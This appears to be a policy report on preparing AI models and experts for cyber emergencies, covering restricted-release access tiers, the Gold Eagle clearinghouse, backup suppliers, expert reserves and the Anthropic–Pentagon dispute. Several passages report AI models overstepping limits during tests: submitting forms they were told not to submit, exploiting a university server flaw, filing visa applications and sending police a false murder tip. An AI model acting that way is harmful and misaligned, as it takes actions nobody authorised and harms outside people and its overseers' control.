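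A model that helps defenders find security flaws can also help attackers find them, so developers block many cyber requests from the public. In a *restricted release*, a developer gives selected defenders a stronger model or removes some of the blocks for them. Responders in a cyber emergency would probably need this kind of access.

Anthropic merged its two programmes for defenders into one with three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026):

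| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators and some individual researchers | A few days |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised simulated attacks | Government and company red teams, and testing firms | Possibly a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids | A small group of verified organisations | With the US government |

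The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. Anthropic ran its Opus 5.5 model 50 times on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require multistage cyber operations. With the public safeguards, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The challenges mostly test attacking, so the low score under Defense Access is weak evidence of how often the filters would interrupt somebody repairing a water plant. But because the filters stopped most attempts at that tier, an agency that expects to rehearse attacks on controllers should apply for a higher tier well before it needs one.

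A reply within a few days would be much faster than the two months CISA waited for Mythos Preview in the spring. But Anthropic chooses users by their work and credentials. The US government helps review applicants for the top tier, which gives it influence over who gets in but not priority when the service is full. An agency that wants priority should get it in its contract. With some exceptions, the programme also requires Anthropic to keep users' data to check for misuse, and a utility would need to accept this before an attack.

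The releases have been useful to defenders. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's original programme for sharing Mythos models, found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to the company. The members also have to repair these flaws, and the figure does not show how many they had fixed.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and the company planned to use Daybreak to widen access and offer looser cyber safeguards. An emergency planner would need OpenAI, like Anthropic, to promise how quickly it will approve a responder and whose requests it will serve first.

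Allied governments are in a weaker position. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. The institute had been Britain's route to the first Mythos model. Testing a model before release is different from using it in an emergency, but a government does not have standing access if the developer can refuse it each new model.

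### Gold Eagle and the flood of reported flaws

When AI finds thousands of security flaws, someone has to determine which are real, which are duplicates and which to fix first. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for this work, under an executive order Trump had signed six weeks earlier. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, and officials planned to use Mythos to search for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

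When a company or researcher submits a flaw that an AI system has found, Gold Eagle checks the report, removes duplicates and sends selected cases to VINCE. Researchers and software makers can use this Carnegie Mellon University platform to prepare a repair before the flaw becomes public. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that VINCE has run since 2020 and that CISA already used it. VINCE was therefore ready to use, and only the AI-assisted sorting is new.

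Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It is also not meant for reporting attacks in progress. Listing software flaws faster would have done little to stop the July attacks on water systems, which hit exposed controllers. The executive order may help small utilities more directly, because it instructs CISA to give them easier access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

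The White House claimed in its launch announcement (reproduced in EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*) that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. There appear to be no published figures since then on the number of flaws it has confirmed or the number companies have fixed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises overblown but expected some help with setting priorities.

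A real emergency came in October, when researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. CISA urged everyone to install the fixes on 21 October. Five days later it gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to do so, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. CISA already had the power to set that deadline, at least for federal systems, through its catalogue of exploited flaws and a binding directive from June, both of which predate Gold Eagle.

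### The law that protects companies when they share

Companies have good reason to hesitate before telling the government about an unrepaired flaw, because the information could leak, a regulator could use it against them, or a customer could sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by protecting companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure rules when they share information about cyber threats and defences. According to The Record, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

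The law has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It now runs until 11 December 2026, when most of the Defense Production Act also expires. The House has voted to extend it to 2035 in its defence bill. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, refuses to support a long renewal unless it bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

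The most likely outcome is another short extension, because Congress has renewed the law in its stopgap spending bills. But as of 1 December, lawmakers had not agreed on a new stopgap bill, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

A lapse might do less harm than the official suggested. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share cyber threat information. He has not seen "too much change" during the past year of uncertainty, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would hurt Gold Eagle more than his alliance, since a new clearinghouse needs companies that have not shared before.

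Renewing the law would also leave some doubt about how it applies to AI, because it predates generative AI. Daniel wants Congress to add newer threats to its definitions, though he thinks the existing wording could cover much of what companies need. The law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, advises companies to check whether the law covers what they plan to share, and suggests contract terms could fill gaps. The Treasury could publish standard terms now, so that a company with an urgent flaw to report in mid-December would not have to wait for its lawyers.

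### Switching from one supplier to another

The Pentagon has already tried to switch suppliers gradually. After his administration's dispute with Anthropic over usage terms, Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, was confident it could do so without much disruption. But in May, intelligence analysts still depended on Anthropic's models, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems, according to the New York Times report in the Miami Herald. A cloud failure or a court order could remove a model in an afternoon, without the months of warning these users had.

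Suppose CISA's analysts use one model to read the control programs of 500 water plants, and the model fails on the second day. The analysts might be able to log in to the backup in a minute, but their prompts may work worse there because they adjusted the wording over months to suit the first model. One model might list every suspicious instruction when asked for "problems", while another lists only the three it ranks as most serious. CISA should keep a tested version of each important prompt for both models.

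The tools that connect a model to other software are harder to move. An agent that searches a plant's logs has to send its request in a form that the log system accepts, and suppliers handle this differently. GenAI.mil's users had built more than 100,000 custom agents by July. If 1 per cent of them mattered in an emergency and each took two hours to convert and check, 50 engineers would need five working days. An agency could avoid most of this work by keeping its connections in software that it controls and that works with several models.

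CISA also needs a way to tell whether the backup is good enough. It could keep 200 control programs with known faults and some with none, and run both models on them every month. False alarms matter as much as faults found, because each one takes up the time of one of a plant's few technical employees. The backup must also have the same security approval and restricted-release tier as the main model, or its filters may refuse the requests.

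Staff experience with the backup model is the easiest part to overlook. An analyst who has used one model for a year knows which of its answers to distrust. The backup will make different mistakes, and she won't learn to recognize them unless she uses it regularly, perhaps one day a week. A manager could test the team's readiness by switching off the main model without warning on an ordinary workday and measuring how long the team takes to produce an analysis of the same quality. The Pentagon has published no such results for GenAI.mil.

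### Would an older model be good enough?

An agency could also keep an older model on its own machines as a last resort. The developer could not switch it off remotely, staff would already know its faults, and nobody would have to approve it during a crisis. The contract would need to let the agency keep using the model even after a dispute with the developer, though an open-weight model would usually require no such agreement.

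An older model would probably be good enough for much emergency work, such as summarising logs, translating messages, searching equipment manuals and drafting warnings to utilities. In May the military and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's older models for daily work while they tested Mythos for finding security flaws, which seems a sensible division. An older model's training data will not cover a flaw discovered last week, but an analyst can give it the advisory.

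The newest model matters most when a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker does. Even then, an older model can partly make up for being less capable by being available sooner. If an old model finds 70 of 100 flaws on the first day and a new one would find 90 on the tenth, the old one lets engineers start on 70 repairs more than a week sooner. But attackers with a newer model may concentrate on the 30 flaws the old one missed. CISA could estimate this risk by including recently discovered flaws in its monthly test, and could replace the stored model when it falls too far behind.

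Storing a model's weights is cheap, but keeping the model usable takes regular work. It needs chips with enough memory, software that still runs on those chips, and people who have used the model recently. An agency that just kept the weights on a disk in a safe would have a cold reserve. An agency that used the old model for some routine work every week would find broken connections before an emergency.

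## Calling on AI experts in a crisis

An agency with reserved chips and an approved model still needs people who can tell when the model is going wrong. Anthropic's tests in 2026 produced examples of what these people would have to notice. In one test, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in web forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic found that in some more serious incidents, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet.

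Either fault could do serious damage during a wave of attacks on water plants. An engineer might ask the model to draft a change to a pump controller and find that it had already installed the change. A model that mistook a live plant for a simulation might try things that no operator would allow. Someone who had read hundreds of records of the model's behaviour might anticipate the problem, but a plant's one to three technical employees probably would not.

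### The people a response needs

| Role | Work in the emergency | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Model specialist | Judges which of the model's findings to trust | Recent practice with the same model |
| Integration engineer | Connects the model to plant data and limits what it can change | Accounts, an approved laptop and a test system |
| Behaviour investigator | Works out why the model did something odd | Permission to read the model's logs |
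| Infrastructure engineer | Keeps the chips and the software on them running | Access to the data centre or cloud account |
| Control-systems engineer | Decides whether a repair is safe to install | Knowledge of the plant and the utility's consent |
| Agency coordinator | Decides which plants get help first | Authority to decide, and everyone's phone number |

One person can fill two of these roles in a small response, but a long response needs many more people than the table suggests. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled day and night takes just over four people working 40 hours each, and keeping ten filled takes 42.

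Most of the experts' paperwork should be finished before the crisis. A US security clearance can take months and normally requires citizenship, which many AI researchers lack. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 beneficiaries approved for H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, though this does not show how many work there now. Since most water-plant data is unclassified, CISA could use many foreign experts after a lighter background check. But they also need secure immigration status, and Rahman reports that Anthropic has warned investors of possible "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

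Each expert also needs a defined legal position. Before working on a pump's controller, a volunteer will want to know who would pay if the pump failed after they followed CISA's instructions. Pay is a problem mainly for long service. Ordinary federal salary scales stop at about $200,000, and experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that.

Familiarity between the experts and the agency is harder to arrange than any of this, because they have to spend time together. The COVID-19 computing consortium had plenty of experts, but its weak links to the people treating patients limited what it achieved in the short term. An AI specialist who has spent two days at a water plant will at least know whom to ask before proposing a repair.

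### Permanent staff and temporary exchanges

A government can keep experts available in four main ways. The starting times below are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Time to start work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Hours | They know the agency and have accounts | Pay, and skills that go out of date |
| Temporary exchange | Hours for people already there, months for new ones | Current knowledge of a developer's methods | They go back to their employer |
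| Reserve of outside experts | Days, if they have trained | Many people at a low peacetime cost | Their employers may need them too |
| Supplier's duty to send engineers | Hours or days, if the contract sets a deadline | They know the exact model | The supplier has its own interests |

Government AI institutes are probably the best source of permanent staff, because testing a model for failures is close to what the model specialist does in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited heavily from the laboratories, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its technology chief, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, is much smaller. Neither was set up to run an emergency service at night and at weekends. Their staff are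 also somewhat less useful when a developer withholds a new model from them, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

Talent exchanges bring in people with fresher knowledge. Under 10 U.S.C. 1599g, a private company's employee can work in the Pentagon for three months to two years, extendable to four. The company keeps paying the employee's salary. The employee must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest rules and may not have access to information that would be commercially valuable to the company. An older programme under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers universities and nonprofits but excludes ordinary companies.

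A staff exchange that begins during a crisis starts too late to help much. The benefit comes after the exchange, when the visitor has gone back to a developer and knows the agency's staff and systems. CISA could ask every departing visitor to join a reserve and return for a few days of practice each year.

### The National Defense Executive Reserve

The United States already has a legal framework for such a reserve. President Eisenhower established the National Defense Executive Reserve in 1956 so that experienced people from business could fill senior government posts in a war. The Defense Production Act now authorizes it, and Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, sets the current rules.

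Any agency can set up a unit of people with recognised expertise who are not full-time federal employees, and train them in peacetime. The agency can call up the unit only if the secretary of homeland security determines in writing that an emergency affecting national defence exists and that the agency needs the unit. The agency head must also notify the president's homeland security adviser.

The procedure is simple enough to complete in a day, but no agency appears to have an active unit, so there would be nobody to call. The statute provides for "executive positions", which fits someone directing a response better than an engineer reading the model's logs. The reserve's legal authority will also lapse in December, along with most of the Act, unless Congress renews it.

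CISA could start with a small reserve. If it enrolled 40 AI specialists and paid each $2,000 a day for ten days of training a year, the reserve would cost $800,000 a year, compared with $16 million for 40 permanent staff at $400,000 each. These figures are invented, and the reserve would be much less useful than permanent staff between emergencies, but the low cost makes it odd that nobody has tried this.

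### Detachment 201

The Army's Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, brings senior technology executives into the Army Reserve as part-time advisers with the rank of lieutenant colonel. It began with four executives in June 2025 and added three in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). According to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), the Navy plans to copy the idea.

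The seven include the technology chiefs of Palantir, Meta and Cloudflare. The Army now describes two others as former senior employees of OpenAI. The unit therefore has little current knowledge of how the strongest models behave, and it was not designed to provide that knowledge. Its first members advised on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defences against drones. Seven people are also too few to staff even two posts around the clock.

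Members are reservists who have to meet the Army's height and weight standards, pass a fitness test and complete annual training, as Defense One (2025) reported. The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in a civilian from more than 18 months to about six. This is a big improvement for recruitment, but anyone the Army wants in an emergency still has to apply long before it begins.

The unit's conflict-of-interest rules have changed, or at least become clearer, since it began. In June 2025 *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* described "virtually no systemic oversight" of conflicts between the officers' duties and their companies' defence business. A year later an Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). They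 also disclose their finances confidentially and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from taking part in choosing suppliers.

These rules protect the Army's purchasing, but they waste some of the expertise. The Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop that Palantir's Shyam Sankar could not work on AI programmes in his reserve role, and praised his help with managing talent. If CISA applied the same rule to an Anthropic engineer, she could not work on Claude, which might be the only reason to call her.

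A narrower rule would work better in an emergency. The engineer could diagnose Claude's faults and propose repairs, while a permanent official decided whether to keep using Claude or buy more of it. The agency would record her advice so others could check it later. US law lets an official waive the conflict rule in writing when the financial interest is too small to affect the work, but an engineer whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares would probably not qualify. CISA's lawyers should therefore settle the limits of each expert's role at enrolment.

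### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union pays private companies to keep responders available. Its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of services that security companies have promised in advance. National cyber authorities can call on it during a significant or large-scale attack on important sectors, including drinking water. EU institutions and some partner countries can also use it.

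A national authority that needs help applies to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and explains what it has already done for itself. ENISA has to reply within 48 hours. If requests compete, it considers factors such as the severity of each attack and the risk that it will spread across borders. The company and the government it is helping then sign a specific agreement that covers liability. ENISA can prepare a template for this agreement, without which the legal negotiations might take longer than ENISA's decision.

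The Act also deals sensibly with the problem of paying people to wait. If a government does not need all the response work it has been promised, the company can spend the unused time on preparedness work, such as testing a utility's defences or training its staff. For example, if a contract covers 1,000 days of work a year and attacks use up 300, the other 700 can go into exercises and tests, in which the company's people get to know the systems they may later have to repair. The contract should hold some days back until the end of the year so that the exercises do not leave the government without help if an attack comes in December.

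The European Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run the reserve for three years, or €12 million a year. At an illustrative price of €1,500 a day, €12 million buys 8,000 days of expert work, or about 300 for each of the 27 member states. A team of ten could spend a month in each country, but that would be much too little if hundreds of water plants in several countries needed help at once. There seems to be no published record of how often governments have called on the reserve, how quickly teams arrived or what each call cost, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

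Companies must show that their management structure will not create conflicts of interest, and that their staff are cleared where a member state requires it. They are security firms rather than frontier developers. They can find an intruder in a network, but most would know little more than CISA about why a model had started to misreport a controller's memory. An AI version of the reserve would have to contract separately for model specialists and have them train with the security firms.

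### The visa applications and the demand for help

A supplier's own engineers know its models best. In October 2026 the Trump administration told Anthropic to help organisations that its models had affected. The case indicates how far a government can go in demanding such help without a contract.

One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A spokesman said the department processed none of them because all 20 were incomplete (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). Officials said the model had not broken into any of the department's systems.

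The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said it expected Anthropic to "immediately provide remediation services to the affected entities and any harmed Americans". According to MeriTalk (2026), the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that officials had told Anthropic to "get in there and assist the entities", patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

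There is no public evidence that Anthropic's engineers then repaired anything at the State Department. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Search Engine Journal reported that the company also cut off its models' access to the live internet in all internal evaluations. The cutoff should prevent similar incidents, but it changes only Anthropic's own systems.

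The department may have had nothing to patch, since the form worked as intended and staff never processed the applications. Clayton's words fit some of the other incidents better. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so some of those systems may still have needed repairs. It is also unknown whether Anthropic's engineers helped with them.

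The legal authority for the demand was weak. The task force called notification and repair "not optional", but it cited only a memorandum of understanding with the AI companies, presumably the voluntary accord they had signed in late September. It named no statute or penalty. A month earlier, Axios had reported that Congress had passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents or who should investigate them. Clayton presented the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which suggests that the law did not yet require it.

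Anthropic still had good reasons to cooperate. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate the company, and a senior Pentagon official. But Clayton's main argument was that a company is responsible for what its product does. That argument would not apply if foreign attackers hit 500 water plants without using Claude and CISA wanted Anthropic's help.

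### Writing the duty into a contract

Anthropic has offered its engineers' help voluntarily. During its dispute with the Pentagon, it promised to keep supplying models, "with continuing support from our engineers", during the move to other suppliers, for as long as the government allowed. In June, after export controls took its best models offline, its technical staff met White House officials online and were in Washington within days, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flies Staff To Washington To Patch Up White House Dispute* (2026). The company had a strong commercial reason to hurry, so CISA could not count on the same speed in an emergency that did not affect the company.

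A contract can give the developer a reason to help. It should state how many engineers the developer will provide, in which roles, and how soon they will join a call or arrive in person. Most could work remotely, which saves travel and lets one specialist help several plants. The agency should pay for a few exercises a year and name a substitute for each engineer, because AI engineers change jobs often.

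Outside evaluators should investigate the supplier's model alongside the supplier's own engineers. If Claude had damaged a pump, Anthropic would have an interest in finding that the plant had set it up badly. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an initial eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend. An agency could sign a similar agreement in advance with an evaluator that has no stake in the findings. The evaluator would need the right to read the model's logs within hours, because the plant would have to decide quickly whether to switch the model off.

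Detecting problems is also the developer's job. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The tip went into a spam filter, and Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September. Search Engine Journal reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The police could not tell that a model had written the message, but Anthropic had the records.

### When the experts' own companies need them

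In a large cyberattack, several organizations would need the same experts at once. Dane Knecht of Detachment 201 is also the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, whose network protects many websites from attack. The Army can in principle order him to duty, but during a wave of cyberattacks he would probably do more good at Cloudflare.

Frontier developers would be in a similar position. They would have to keep their services running under heavier demand, look for attackers among their own users and protect their model weights. Suppose a developer has 60 people who know its newest model well. If it needs 25 to run the service and 20 to investigate misuse, it can lend 15, enough to staff three posts around the clock. A government that had counted on all 60 would be 45 people short from the first day.

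Each developer should therefore tell the government in advance how many people it must keep, and pledge only some of the rest. A central register would stop agencies from relying on the same engineer both as a reservist and as part of a supplier's team. Officials should also ask whether they need to call up an expert at all, since a few hours of advice by telephone or a written guide to the model's known faults would often be enough.

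### Ordering people to work

The law gives officials little power to force an unwilling expert to help. A rated order cannot stop a company's engineers from resigning, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. Courts have accepted military conscription as an exception, but Congress would have to authorise a draft. The Selective Service System, which keeps the register for a military draft, has a standby plan for calling up health workers, but Congress would have to authorise that too.

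Reservists are different because they agreed in advance that the government could call them up. Miller described the officers of Detachment 201 as "deployable assets". Even so, compulsion is poorly suited to this work because an official who needs a specialist to find a model's errors usually can't tell whether the specialist has looked hard.

Protecting volunteers is likely to produce more help. Federal law gives military reservists the right to return to their civilian jobs after service, and in 2022 Congress extended this right to the on-call workers whom FEMA sends to disasters. Civilian AI experts would need the same protection and a limit on the length of each call-up. They should also know what kind of work they are agreeing to. An engineer might be willing to spend a month repairing water plants but refuse to help choose military targets, so an agreement that allowed both would probably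 attract fewer people.

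## Commandeering, company refusals and trust

An engineer who objects to choosing military targets can decline to join a reserve, but a company that already supplies the military has to object during contract negotiations and can lose far more than the contract if it refuses. *Commandeering* means using state power to take control of a company's products, facilities or decisions without its free agreement. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to do this to Anthropic, then tried to shut the company out of government work instead. The dispute, which is still in the courts, is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government and a frontier developer disagree about how officials may use a model.

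### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on most of what happened next, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

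The Pentagon's usage terms for Claude were looser than the public's. They allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical means to block a prohibited use or switch off a deployed model.

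For months, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", with no further restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

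Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who negotiated on its behalf, said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage terms.

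### From a memorandum to a ban

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued his memorandum requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

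Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

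At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline if Hegseth meant Washington time, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

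Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei described the "safety layer" reportedly agreed in that deal as "safety theater". OpenAI is a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his opinion needs some discounting.

Other agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools for all of the department's users, including those at CISA. The dispute over weapons and surveillance therefore affected an agency that would help defend water plants, although neither limit has much to do with that work.

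The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. A *supply chain risk* designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain systems because somebody might sabotage or subvert them. The whole rationale was a four-page memo Michael had written on 2 March. In it, he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for distrusting the company. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said he thought they were "very close".

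### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. On 26 March, Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco, which stopped the government from enforcing its measures while the case went on. In her opinion, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked, and that the case was about whether it could go further. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had agreed that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and could not tell Lin why Hegseth had announced it.

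The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation as it stood on 27 February and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Judge Lin suspended the order for seven days, so it took effect 34 days after Trump's ban. This was fast for federal litigation, but many emergencies would be over by then.

The second court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Contractors could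 use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

The courts' final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| What the court thought prompted the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
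| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation stands |

Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a chance to respond and misused the statute. She noted that the government's reasons had shifted. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued that the company might "poison" a future update. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they deploy it, and the government did not explain in its records why those tests would miss a poisoned one. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

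Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a two-to-one majority of the D.C. Circuit, held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from one agency's researchers and on the company's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the second statute, like the first, required malicious intent.

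Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the California district court's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude in the operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

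Both rulings could be right about the law because the statutes differ. Their conclusions about motive are harder to reconcile, since both rest on the same facts and record, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out. The D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

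On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that it will rehear the case, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

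### The government's case

The government argues that the military's lawful use of a tool should not depend on the supplier's consent, because elected leaders and the officials they appoint are accountable for national defence and company executives are not. It also argues that a supplier with a veto might use it in an emergency, or fail to respond at all.

Officials have made versions of this argument throughout the dispute. In April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the military needed "full access" to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge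 signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

The premise about accountability is sound, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, it supports the government's right to decide what the military does, which is different from a right to any particular company's product. Congress is also elected, and its statutes set the conditions under which officials can compel or exclude a supplier.

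A company's power to block a use of its model depends on whether its veto is contractual or technical. If a commander uses Claude on a classified network in a way the contract forbids, Claude keeps working and Anthropic doesn't find out. The company could at most claim breach of contract later, if it learned of the use. A usage term therefore can't stop the commander, though one who respects contracts would still lose time calling for an exception. If the same model ran through an API, Anthropic could cut off the account.

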